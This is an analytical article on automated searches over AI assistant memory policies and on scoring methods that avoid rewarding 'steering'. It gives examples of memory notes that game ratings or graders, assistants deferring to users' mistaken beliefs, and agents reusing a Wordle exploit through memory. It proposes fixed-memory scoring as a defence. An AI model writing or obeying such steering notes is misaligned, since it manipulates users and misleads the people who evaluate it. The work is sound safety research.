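# Scoring AI memory policies without rewarding influence on future sessions

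## Memory policies and how searches choose among them

By default, an AI assistant built on a large language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers can add persistent memory, where the assistant writes notes during or after a conversation and software adds some of those notes to the model's input when the user returns. What to write down and what to bring back are design choices. In the past year or so, several research groups have automated those choices with searches that try many memory designs and keep the ones that score best on later tasks.

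Scoring can cause problems. A note may raise later scores because it helps the assistant help the user, or because it changes how the user behaves, what the later assistant attempts, or how generously somebody grades the result. A search based only on the score cannot distinguish these causes. Developers can change how they score, but this usually makes the memory work less well. Weighing these tradeoffs requires defining some terms first.

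### From one conversation to a later prompt

A *session* is one bounded conversation or task. Within the system, only the *memory store* carries over when a session ends, though the user also keeps recollections, habits and expectations of the assistant. The store is made up of *entries*, which can be sentences about the user, summaries, stretches of raw transcript or pieces of code. The *writer* is the part of the system that puts entries into the store, and the *reader* is the part that acts on them later. Often they are the same language model running at different times. The *memory policy* is the prompt, program or trained model that determines what the assistant stores, rewrites, deletes and retrieves.

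*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the cycle with a travel chat. A user asks for a two-day trip to Tokyo on $1,500. The assistant looks up a saved profile that lists a mid-range budget and proposes a day's route by train and metro. The user likes it but wants a seafood dinner and fewer transfers. The system then saves the entry "prefer trains; fewer transfers" and logs that the user accepted the itinerary.

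Suppose the same user returns in spring to ask about Kyoto. The model that answers has no trace of the Tokyo conversation. Before it responds, a retrieval step compares the new request with the stored entries, commonly using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and picks the closest few. The software adds these to the prompt alongside the user's message. The prompt now contains a line about trains and transfers as well as the question about Kyoto, so the model plans a route with one change instead of four.

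The policy determined each of those steps. Under a different one, the system might have stored the whole Tokyo conversation, ignored the remark about transfers as a passing complaint, or deleted it after six months. The reader usually can't see the conversation behind the note, so it treats whatever the writer put there as a fact about the user.

Huang and colleagues separate this user-centric memory from agent-centric memory, in which an agent keeps lessons from its own work, such as which steps solved a puzzle. Published searches cover both kinds.

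### The search loop

A *memory-policy search* is an outer loop around the cycle of writing and reading. A proposer, these days usually a language model, suggests a candidate policy. An agent runs with it over a batch of sessions, an evaluator scores the results, and the search keeps the promising candidates and varies them to get the next ones. The search chooses among candidates by a *multi-session score*, which is a candidate's performance summed or averaged over sessions that read what it wrote earlier. Everything except the policy should stay constant, so that a difference in score reflects a difference in policy. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for agents that browse websites and interpret images, in which the agent, the environment and the evaluator are fixed and only the memory program is optimised.

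The search also depends on what the proposing model can read. If it has only the score, it can do little better than trial and error. Transcripts let it identify which entries came before which successes and write a policy that produces more entries of that sort.

**ALMA.** *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes ALMA, a system that searches over memory designs written in Python. A "Meta Agent" running on GPT-5 writes the designs, each of which must contain two functions. The update function runs after a task and stores what happened, and the retrieve function runs before a task and returns material for the prompt. The Meta Agent can use any databases and model calls to implement them.

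To score a design, Xiong and colleagues split a set of tasks in half. A small model, GPT-5-nano, works through the first half with no memory. The design's update function then processes the logs one by one, so that the store after task *j* is D_j = U(τ_j, f_j, D_{j−1}), where τ_j is the log of the task, f_j is the feedback on it and D_{j−1} is the previous store. GPT-5-nano then attempts the second half, using context that the retrieve function supplies from the store. The store stays frozen during the search. The score is the mean success rate over the second half.

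Every design goes into an archive, good or bad. At each step the Meta Agent draws up to five of them as parents, and the odds of drawing a design rise with

J = σ(f − f₀) − α log(1 + t),

where f is its success rate, f₀ the success rate without memory, t the number of times the search has already drawn it, σ an S-shaped function that squashes the gain into a fixed range, and α the strength of the penalty for repeated draws. Mediocre designs therefore still get descendants. This seems to pay: on a benchmark of simulated household chores, always varying the current best gave a design that reached 77.1% with a stronger model, where the archive method's design reached 87.1%.

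The search produced 43 designs in eleven steps. For each parent design, the Meta Agent reads the source code, the success rate and a sample of second-half tasks, including the retrieved text, what the agent then did and whether it worked. It is instructed to label each retrieved memory as useful, potentially useful, irrelevant or empty, and to explain how the useful ones would help. Averaged over the chores and three kinds of text-based game, the winning designs raised GPT-5-nano's success rate from 6.1% to 12.3%, which is still low but better than the 8.6% achieved with the best hand-built memory.

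**MemEvolve** (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) limits the search to four parts of a memory system: how it encodes an experience, stores it, retrieves it, and manages the store afterwards by merging or forgetting entries. The search starts from a hand-designed system and runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, each candidate starts with an empty store and fills it while the agent works through 60 tasks, 20 of them repeated from the previous round to make the comparison more stable. An entry written early in the batch can affect how the agent handles a later task, and therefore what the candidate writes next. ALMA lacks this feedback because the agent in its first half never sees the memory.

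The outer loop compares candidates on task success, token consumption (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and latency. It ranks first the candidates that no rival beats on one measure without doing worse on another, and orders those by success. The reported runs had three rounds, and in each one Zhang and colleagues kept only the top design and produced three variants of it. The model that writes the variants receives success indicators, token costs and a description of each task. It can also replay the full record of what the agent did, which it uses to list defects for each of the four slots.

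**MAPE** is the search closest to a consumer assistant. In *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026) use it to evolve whole programs for conversational memory from very simple seeds, one of which stores nothing. Each program builds a store from a conversation history, retrieves evidence for a question, and may rework that evidence before a fixed model answers. A second model marks the answer right or wrong against a reference. One version of the search optimises accuracy alone, and the other weighs accuracy against the cost of running the memory. The programs selected from both versions beat all the hand-designed memory systems in the comparison.

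Each run has 20 steps, with one new candidate per step. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, can read the code, results and execution traces of every earlier candidate. It also gets a written diagnosis from a separate agent, whose job is to group the wrong answers and follow each group back to the earliest operation that made the failure inevitable.

Ding and colleagues take their conversations from two public benchmarks. One of them, LoCoMo, has ten long conversations between invented people in the version now in common use. *AMA* (2026), a paper on another memory system, reports an average of 27 sessions per conversation. The benchmark's questions call for single facts, facts combined from several sessions, dates or general knowledge. According to *Hippocampus* (2026), two language-model agents generated the dialogue from character profiles and a timeline of events, and people then corrected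 it for consistency.

LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of dated chats between a user and an assistant. In the version MAPE uses, each history is about 115,000 tokens long. *LongMemEval* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists the five abilities it tests: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, keeping track of changing facts, and abstaining when there is no good answer.

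The MAPE search itself ran on two of the ten LoCoMo conversations and 100 of the LongMemEval questions.

None of these searches involves a live user. LoCoMo's dialogues were fixed before any candidate program existed, and the text games do not respond to flattery. The grader is the one part that a program might exploit. Under MAPE's marking instructions for LoCoMo, the judging model should be generous and accept any answer that touches on the same topic as the reference, so a program that nudged the answering model towards vaguer, broader answers might in principle score higher without remembering anything better. Ding and colleagues do not report this happening. The three systems show that selection over memory policies finds real gains, but they are not evidence that any search has yet produced a policy that manipulates people. If a company ran the same loop on its customers, or on simulated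 customers who react to what the assistant tells them, a policy could raise its score by influencing them, which these benchmarks do not allow.

### Searching for a policy and training one

All three searches vary text or code that a person can read, and leave the language models' weights unchanged. The alternative is to train a model to manage memory, by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make actions that preceded a high reward more likely. Memory-R1, for example, uses reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to manage and use their memories. Xiong and colleagues describe this line of work as training models to choose among predefined memory operations.

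Search and training both favor whatever raises the score. But training produces a set of weights, whereas a search like MAPE tries 20 candidates and leaves 20 programs with notes on why each one changed. Someone who suspects a searched policy of misbehaving can at least read its code.

### Useful influence and steering

Memory exists to influence later sessions. The seed program in MAPE that stores nothing has no such influence and is worthless as a memory. A better scoring method should therefore target only *cross-session steering*, meaning influence on later sessions that raises the score by changing the user, the later assistant or the grader, without serving the user better.

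Suppose the travel assistant's developer compares memory policies by the star rating users give at the end of each session. The entry about trains and transfers has a useful influence: it makes the Kyoto plan suit the user better, and the user gives five stars for that reason.

Suppose another policy had written this after the Tokyo session: "Rates higher when reminded how well the last trip went. Open with that, and ask for the rating before discussing prices." The later assistant follows the note. The Kyoto plan is no better than before, and perhaps a little worse because prices came up late, but the rating still goes up. This is steering, and a search that ranks policies by stars will rank the policy that produced it higher.

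Researchers who build these searches take precautions. Xiong and colleagues warn that learned components may depart from human intentions to improve a target metric. They ran each design in an isolated environment, and people checked the learned designs for harmful actions such as prompt injection, meaning text planted so that a model will obey it as an instruction. The instructions to MAPE's proposer forbid hard-coded shortcuts that game the score. These measures are sensible for games and recorded dialogues, but they apply to the design, and the note about ratings could get past both sets of precautions. The same code may produce both that note and the note about trains, by asking a language model to record whatever made past sessions go well. The difference appears only in the entries, once real users start talking to the system.

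Some memory entries are hard to classify even when their full text is visible. One example is "Gets overwhelmed by long lists; offer two hotels and recommend one." The user decides faster and gives better ratings, and many people would be grateful for this. But part of the improvement may come from the user never seeing a cheaper hotel that would have made them hesitate, and after a year of being offered only two hotels, they may have stopped comparing prices. To classify the entry, one would have to know whether the user, if shown the eight hotels the assistant left out, would have picked one of those instead. Neither the entry's wording nor the star rating provides that information.

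## How a multi-session score comes to reward steering

A memory entry has no effect until something reads it. It can change a later score only by influencing the assistant that reads it, the user, or whoever grades the result. Useful memories affect scores in the same three ways, so a benchmark that allows them is not necessarily rewarding steering. But a score can reward steering only where the benchmark allows at least one of them, and current benchmarks differ a good deal in which they allow.

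### Three routes to a later score

The most familiar way for a note to affect a later session's score is through the later assistant. Both "Prefer trains; fewer transfers" and the note about asking for the rating before discussing prices work this way, and nothing in the prompt marks one as less legitimate than the other.

One session can influence later ones through the user, outside the system, because people remember conversations that the software has deleted. Suppose the assistant told a user in March that its hotel pick had saved her $200. In June she may trust it more, ask for one hotel instead of a comparison, and rate the answer higher. A memory policy can cause this by saving an entry that changes what the assistant says in one session, and so what the user believes by the next. Saving an entry can also influence users directly if the assistant tells them what it saved. Someone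 who reads "you like quick decisions" may start making quicker ones. Users also change what they ask for. If an assistant handles visa questions badly, people stop asking them, and its average score rises because those hard requests are gone.

The grader may be the user, a paid reviewer, a program that checks the result, or another language model. A memory entry influences the grader through the text the grader sees. For example, a note such as "sound certain and mention the last conversation" could lead a judging model to give the same answer a higher score. When users are the graders, the user route and the grader route overlap, but they are still worth separating because asking for a rating before prices come up changes the rating without changing the user's beliefs or requests.

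### How far entries shift later answers

Several experiments from 2026 found that memory had large effects on the later assistant. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a test that varied only the memory a model received, keeping the memory's position in the prompt and the surrounding text the same. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 93.0 percentage points for a Gemma model, 83.8 for Qwen and 92.2 for Llama. On questions that needed the memory, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 points. The models apparently relied on the distorted memory much as they had on the correct one.

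Saved preferences can matter as much as saved facts. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) compared pairs of runs with the same question and the same saved facts that differed in one line about the user. The questions were about everyday decisions, such as where a user with an attached garage should set up a generator. Adding "Prefers short, simple answers" made all five models more likely to leave out something that would change the decision or protect the user. The share of answers with such an omission rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Most of those answers gave no hint that anything was missing.

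Twenty of the questions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, had no answer that was right for everyone. The models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when memory was neutral, but they did so in 3% to 38% of answers, depending on the model, when memory contained the short-answer preference. This is similar to the entry about offering two hotels and recommending one, because in both cases a pleased user would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

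Cahyono also let the models write their own notes. In one condition, the user mentioned during a chat about something like a dinner menu that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. GPT-6 Luna recorded this as a general trait and saved advice to use gentle, reassuring language. Four of the five models missed critical points more often in later answers on unrelated subjects. Part of the increase came from simply having had an earlier chat. The increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro when compared with the same chat without the remark.

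*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions where the memory store should not have affected the answer. In the median model, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life distorted the answer on 53% of the samples designed to test this. On samples where the store held the user's beliefs and the question called for an objective reply, the median model deferred to the user 97% of the time. These rates don't estimate how often ordinary memories cause trouble, because the samples came from an automated search that favoured stores and questions on which models failed. The researchers then checked the best samples on models that had played no part in the search. The results show that memory entries with these effects exist and that they affect many models.

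### Which routes current benchmarks leave open

Memory entries cannot influence the user in LoCoMo and LongMemEval, because the conversations are recorded in advance. The entries can still affect the model that answers the test questions and, through the wording of its answers, the model that grades them.

ALFWorld, the set of simulated household chores that Xiong and colleagues used for ALMA, has no user. The environment gives a score of 1 if the agent completes the chore and 0 if it runs out of steps, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score. A memory entry could raise it illegitimately only by pointing the later agent to a flaw in the environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents playing ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory kept between games, in a version that contained an exploit involving the hidden solution. Models often needed several games to discover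 the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Some of this repetition may reflect the models' own tendencies more than their memory, and there was no search over memory policies. Still, memory can carry an exploit discovered in one session to the next.

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated users, comes closer to how people use a real assistant. A language model plays 100 users, each with a persona and three preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as answers of at most three sentences. The user brings a problem that the assistant cannot see and keeps a private draft of the solution. If a reply breaks a preference, the user complains and leaves the draft unchanged, even if the reply was helpful. Each user goes through 20 sessions on each of five sets of problems. The benchmark measures the accuracy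 of the final draft, the number of complaints, and the length of the conversation. With memory, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 46.4%, and complaints fell from about three per session to two.

These simulated users respond within a session, so a memory entry can change what they do there. They appear to carry nothing over between sessions, since the prompt that creates them contains only the persona, the preferences (described as non-negotiable), and the current problem. A user flattered in session 3 would not remember it in session 4.

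The grader route is partly open because the simulated user's behaviour produces two of the three measures. A note such as "tell the user the draft looks complete" might end conversations sooner. The simulator also withholds complaints about format while the assistant is asking clarifying questions, so a note to "ask plenty of questions first" could reduce complaints without helping anyone, although it would probably make conversations longer. Mehri and colleagues did not use these measures to search for memory policies. They trained models to write better notes, but the reward came from a judge that read each note, which is related to approval scoring.

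They also ran a study with 19 people, who do remember earlier sessions. Each participant took on a set of preferences and held the assistant to them for three sessions, so the assistant had less opportunity to change what the participant wanted.

| Setting | Later assistant | User | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo and LongMemEval | Open | Closed, since the conversations are recordings | Open through the wording of answers |
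| ALFWorld in ALMA | Open | No user | Closed unless the environment has a flaw |
| MultiSessionCollab | Open | Open within a session, apparently closed between sessions | Partly open |
| Live assistant scored on user ratings | Open | Open | Open |

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer compares three memory policies for the travel assistant over two sessions per user. Each session's score is the share of users who give it five stars. The policy called None stores nothing. Facts stores accurate facts about the user. Steer stores the same facts, adds notes on how to get good ratings, and has the assistant end each session by telling the user what it has learned about them.

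| Policy | Session 1 | Session 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Facts | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Steer | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Every policy starts with an empty store, so None and Facts score the same in session 1. Steer scores slightly lower because its closing remarks annoy a few people. In session 2, Steer scores 0.20 more than None. Accurate facts account for 0.10 of this, the same amount that Facts gains. The steering entries add 0.06 by leading the assistant to ask for the rating at a good moment. The remaining 0.04 comes from a change in the user, who heard in session 1 that they are decisive and trust the assistant's picks, and now asks for one hotel without comparing it with others.

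The search selects Steer, which scores 0.69 against 0.65 for Facts. Without the steering gains, Steer would score 0.70 in session 2 and 0.64 on average. That is 0.01 below Facts, because the closing remarks would still lower Steer's score.

If the developer deleted the store between sessions, the 0.06 gain from steering entries and the useful 0.10 would both disappear. The 0.04 would remain, because it is in the user's head rather than in the store.

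Longer evaluations make things worse. If Steer's advantage of 0.10 over Facts recurs in every session after the first, its lead over *n* sessions is

(0.10(*n* − 1) − 0.02) / *n*.

Steer trails by 0.02 with one session, leads by 0.04 with two, and leads by 0.088 with ten. A developer who adds sessions to measure memory better also gives steering more time to raise the score.

### Incentives that a learner does not find

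The assistant in this example needn't be planning anything. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike argued this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), before anyone was searching over memory policies for language models. They begin with a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that the remaining readers are easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such shifts can be harmless or even the whole purpose of a system. For example, a collision alarm is meant to make collisions less frequent.

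An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and experience, would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it actually behaves that way. A learner that has too little data or is unlucky may not pursue even a revealed incentive.

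The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. If it adjusts itself using only the accuracy of its current prediction, this incentive will normally stay hidden, because the benefit of driving readers away arrives later. But a change in the training procedure can reveal the incentive even if the measure of performance stays the same, and the developer may not realise that the old procedure kept it hidden.

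Hiding an incentive from a system does not rule out the behaviour, which can still happen by accident. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often preferable to giving the system an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed. People change their minds for good reasons, and an incentive to keep preferences fixed would reward the system for preventing that.

### Two tests for a revealed incentive

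In a realistic system, it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden from the learner or the learner is too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore made two tests simple enough that a learner could be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it. A learner fails a test if it gives up present performance to improve its future conditions.

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting 0 for both gives the lowest expected loss at that step. If the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Otherwise the first number will have variance σ². A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes σ² from the expected loss at the next step. Over many steps, this lowers the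 total loss whenever σ² is greater than 0.25, but a learner that only reduces its current loss should never do it.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting always raises the current round's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per round, and always defecting averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues used agents that give future rewards no weight, which they call *myopic*. A myopic agent should defect, so defecting passes the test. Cooperating fails because it sacrifices reward now to leave a better state for later, as Steer does when it gives up 0.02 in session 1.

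Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then put the same learners inside *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every *T* steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The copies include what the learners have learned, so the method can select for behaviour directly. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though neither the reward nor their own training rule had changed.

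Failures became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for the outer loop to copy, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to act.

One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale. By the end of an interval, an agent that has been cooperating is receiving the resulting rewards, so the outer loop ranks it higher. To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to increase the total reward over the last *T* steps. The agents then cooperated only when *T* was greater than 1.

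But population-based training produced cooperation even when *T* was 1 and the outer loop received only a single reward. This seems to happen because an agent's policy is correlated with the state that policy has produced. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous round, so it now receives the benefit. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperating agents, each earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the previous round, so the outer loop copies it. On the next round it earns −1/2, less than the agents that kept cooperating.

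A separate experiment tested this mechanism without an outer loop, using *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. The agent usually repeats its preferred action, so it estimates the value of cooperating mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, where cooperating earns 0, and the value of defecting mostly from rounds that followed defection, where defecting earns −1/2. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. These runs had a rather contrived start, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and an initial state of cooperation. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect.

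Because of the correlation mechanism, scoring only the last session instead of adding up all sessions would not stop the score from rewarding steering. In both tests, population-based training already used only performance on the last step of each interval. In the invented example, scoring session 2 alone would increase Steer's lead over Facts from 0.04 to 0.10. Steer would still begin that session with a store it had written and a user it had changed.

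### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then become more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the top article interested them, and they become more interested in that article's topic.

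The change in who comes back represents self-selection, as when an outlet that runs inflammatory stories keeps readers with extreme views and loses moderate ones. The rise in interest represents the illusory truth effect. Krueger and colleagues cite research finding that people were more likely to believe a fake news story after seeing it once.

One experiment compared groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, across 20 matched trials. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they began. In these runs, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

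More accurate recommenders might change their users more, so the paper also compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Above 60% accuracy, those under selection changed their users more than the others did, but at low accuracy they changed them less. Reassuring results from weak systems therefore call for caution, because an incentive may have no visible effect until the system is capable enough to act on it.

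Some shift is inevitable in this environment because every recommendation changes somebody. The experiment shows that selecting for accuracy alone increased the shift, but only when the mix of user types was roughly even at the start and changed faster than users' interests did. Krueger and colleagues fairly call the environment an "extremely crude representation of reality", and the experiment doesn't measure how much a real assistant would change its users.

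### An assistant that looks one session ahead

In a memory-policy search, the inner learner is the assistant, which often doesn't learn at all because its weights are fixed. It is prompted to handle the current request. The memory writer's instructions may be just as harmless, but a few of its notes will still happen to raise later ratings without helping anyone. The search keeps the policies that lead to more of these notes.

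The search's time horizon therefore depends on how many sessions the score covers and whether a candidate starts from conditions it created itself. It does not depend on the assistant's own horizon. A developer could train the assistant only on single-session rewards, confirm that it never reasons about future conversations, and still select Steer.

One reasonable objection is that a small search might never find a steering policy, let alone identify it as better. Krueger and colleagues tested populations of up to 1,000 and found that population-based training needed a sufficiently large population to produce cooperation. ALMA and MAPE tried a few dozen designs at most. Suppose each session in the invented example is an independent pass or fail. With 100 sessions per policy, chance alone would typically move the difference between Facts and Steer by about 0.07, more than Steer's true lead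 of 0.04. It would take over a thousand sessions per policy for the lead to be twice the noise.

This objection would be stronger if the candidates came from random variation.

### What a proposer can learn from logs

*AutoMem* (2026) includes a pilot study of random search over memory designs. The best design scored 69.7% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, compared with 67.8% for the best existing memory system. The score of one trial had no effect on what the search tried next, and *AutoMem* concludes that random search cannot turn failures into something reusable. Random search is therefore a poor way to find good memory designs, and for the same reason a poor way to find designs that steer future sessions.

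A language model that reads the logs is much better at both. ALMA's proposing model reads the logs of later tasks, along with an earlier suggestion and the change in score that followed it. Its instructions are to explain the change and draw general principles from it.

In a search scored on star ratings, those logs would include conversations with users. Suppose the assistant gets five stars when it asks for a rating before mentioning prices, and three in another conversation when it asks afterwards. A proposer could form a hypothesis from those two transcripts and write "record what leads to high ratings" into its next candidate. Finding the same pattern from scores alone might take a thousand sessions. The proposer would need no bad intentions, since its job is to find out what worked. If it put the instruction into every later candidate, the search would end up with a steering policy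 even if its scores were too noisy to tell Steer from Facts.

Unlike random variation, however, a language model can recognise a manipulative note when it reads one, and may decline to build on it. It is not known how often a model would decline when the note is among hundreds of ordinary ones and the task is to raise the score.

People who build related systems already treat the proposer's access as a risk. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can improve an agent's *harness*, the code that surrounds the model. The improving model can read the agent's past runs, the expected answers and the validation scores. According to the paper, it needs this access to diagnose failures, but the access also creates "substantial opportunities for reward hacking", or ways to raise the score without doing the task as intended. The experiments guarded against, among other things, leaks of protected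 information to the agent and web searches for benchmark answers. They also kept the scoring code where the improving model could not change it. That protects a grader made of code, but a user who gives star ratings can't be kept separate in the same way, because the user takes part in every conversation the assistant has.

### No demonstration so far

There appears to be no published demonstration of a memory-policy search selecting a steering policy, though the literature is young and growing fast, so one may exist. Even if none does, that is weak evidence of what a search would do with live users, since ALMA and MAPE were run without them.

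The closest example is how Pulipaka and colleagues built *PersistBench*. Their automated search varied the contents of memory stores along with the questions, scored them by how much they distorted later answers, and found entries that made models defer to users' mistaken beliefs. That search was designed to find these failures. A search scored on user ratings would not be, but it would reward some of the same entries if users gave higher ratings to an assistant that agreed with them.

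A direct test looks feasible. Someone could give the simulated users in MultiSessionCollab a field recording what each took away from earlier sessions, search for memory policies using those users' ratings, and see whether policies like Steer beat policies like Facts. It would be less clear how far the result applied to people, who may be easier or harder to influence than a language model playing a user.

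## Scoring one session at a time from a fixed memory

In the invented example, Steer wins because its second session starts from a store it wrote and with a user it has already influenced. *Fixed-memory scoring* removes both advantages. The developer scores one session that starts from a store the candidate did not write, and discards whatever the candidate writes.

### The procedure

Before the search starts, the developer prepares a set of test cases, each with a memory store, a user and a request. One case for the travel assistant might combine thirty entries about a user's past trips with that user's question about Kyoto. Every candidate then goes through the same steps:

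1. The software loads the prepared store for the case.
2. It restores the user to the same starting state.
3. The candidate runs one session, retrieving entries and acting on them.
4. The evaluator scores the session.
5. The software deletes everything the candidate wrote and moves on to the next case.

Over *K* cases, the score of a policy *p* is

F(p) = [r(p, m₁, u₁) + … + r(p, m_K, u_K)] / K,

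where r is the score of a session, m_k is the prepared store in case *k* and u_k is the user's starting state. Neither m_k nor u_k depends on *p*, so a policy can raise its score only through what it does during the session.

Software can easily restore a simulated user by reloading the prompt that holds the user's state, but nobody can restore a real person. The nearest equivalent is to assign people to candidate policies at random, so that the groups start out alike on average, and score one session per person. Each person's memory store would also have to be about that person, so a single default policy would need to take notes on everyone before the test.

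Some existing evaluations work much like this. For PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues put prepared memories into a system prompt and had a judging model grade single replies. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reuses the benchmark's 500 pairs of memories and questions to compare ways of presenting memories to a model. The memories in each pair stay the same, so a difference in failure rates reflects the presentation.

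*Memory-R1* (2025) also starts from prepared memory banks, but its training rewards the model for what it writes to them. For each turn of a LoCoMo dialogue, GPT-4o-mini builds a memory bank from the preceding 24 turns. The model in training then chooses whether to add, update or delete entries, and its reward depends on whether a second model later answers a question correctly. Fixed-memory scoring would discard those changes before any model could read them.

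### What the score selects for

This scoring still selects for better retrieval. A candidate that finds the entry about transfers when the user asks about Kyoto will plan a better route than one that brings up an old remark about hotel pillows. The score also depends on how the assistant uses retrieved entries and on everything else it does in the session, such as asking questions or checking a timetable.

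This scoring method gives no signal about what to store, rewrite or delete for later sessions. Two policies that otherwise behave identically during the session will score the same on average, even if one writes careful notes and the other writes nonsense. Long sessions are a small exception, because the assistant may write a note early on and read it back an hour later. That note can earn credit, but only for its effect within the session.

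*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that when developers optimise the writer and the answering model together, better answers may come from better reading rather than better memory. With a fixed store, developers know that any improvement did not come from the notes.

If the score also penalises the use of tokens and time, as in MemEvolve, fixed-memory scoring would lead the search to favour policies that write nothing, because writing a note would use both and never bring any benefit. The developer would have to leave the tokens and time used for writing out of the score.

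Steering within a session is still possible. Suppose a candidate's own instructions tell the assistant to ask for the rating before it mentions prices. Fixed-memory scoring rewards this trick because it happens entirely within one session.

The prepared stores need checking for the same reason. If one of them contains the note about asking for ratings early, candidates that retrieve and obey such notes will score higher. The search would then select candidates that are easy to steer, even though none of them had written a steering note.

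### ALMA's static mode

ALMA also scores each candidate design with a frozen memory, but the candidate writes that memory first, in a *collection phase*. The scored tasks follow in a *deployment phase*. In *static mode* the memory stays fixed during deployment, while in *dynamic mode* the agent keeps updating it. Xiong and colleagues used only static mode during the search, to reduce variance, then tested the finished designs in both modes. On household chores that differed from those in the collection phase, ALMA's design reached 84.1% in dynamic mode.

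Static mode therefore gives credit for writing. If a candidate's update function recorded a flaw in a game that let the agent win without playing properly, the candidate's score would go up. Only writes made during deployment could earn nothing, and static mode doesn't allow those.

In a version of ALMA with real users, a policy like Steer could not change the user before the scored session, because the agent has no memory during collection. It could still write steering notes from the logs and gain from them.

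*MemEvolve* calls similar modes "offline" and "online", and its own search is closer to the online kind.

### Delicate state and the incentive to control it

The theory behind fixed-memory scoring predates searches over memory policies. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) ask how to train an agent that should not use some part of its environment to get a higher reward. They call this part *delicate state*, and define it as both *subtle* (it is hard to specify a reward for it) and *manipulable* (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). Their example is a person's political beliefs.

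A user's trust in an assistant fits this definition well, because nobody can specify the right amount of trust for each user, and an assistant that tried to increase it could easily do damage. The memory store fits at least partly. A bad note can mislead every later session, and the entry about offering two hotels shows how hard it can be to specify which notes are good.

Farquhar and colleagues use the *instrumental control incentive* to describe when an agent has a reason to manipulate such state. An agent that acts optimally has this incentive over a variable X if its expected utility would change if X behaved as though the agent had taken some other action, while everything else followed from the action it actually took.

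A *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show what affects what, gives a simple test for this. For a single decision, the diagram admits an incentive to control X exactly when a directed path leads from the agent's action through X to the agent's utility.

In a memory-policy search, the choice of policy corresponds to the action and the score to the utility. A multi-session score has at least two forbidden paths. One runs from the policy through the store to the next session's score, and the other runs through the user. The diagram does not distinguish useful influence from steering, so Facts and Steer both use the first path.

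### Scoring an action as if the delicate state had followed a default

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by changing what the agent optimises. Their *path-specific objective* scores an action *a* by

U(a, Z(ā)),

up to an additive constant. Here Z is the delicate state, ā is a default action, and Z(ā) is the value that Z would have had under the default. The agent gets full credit for effects that bypass Z. It gets none for changing Z, because the calculation replaces the changed value with the default one. In the diagram, this amounts to deleting every arrow that leads from the action to the delicate state, including those that pass through other parts of the environment. No forbidden path is left.

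The designer has to decide what the default is, and the paper suggests three ways of doing so:

- A *policy baseline* works out how the delicate state would develop under some trusted policy.
- A *state baseline* applies a rule for how the state normally changes.
- A *fixed state* simply keeps the current value.

Fixed-memory scoring is the fixed-state version, applied to the memory store and the user for one session. A policy baseline would allow longer tests. The developer could have a trusted policy take notes over ten sessions and score each candidate starting from the store as it stood before each session.

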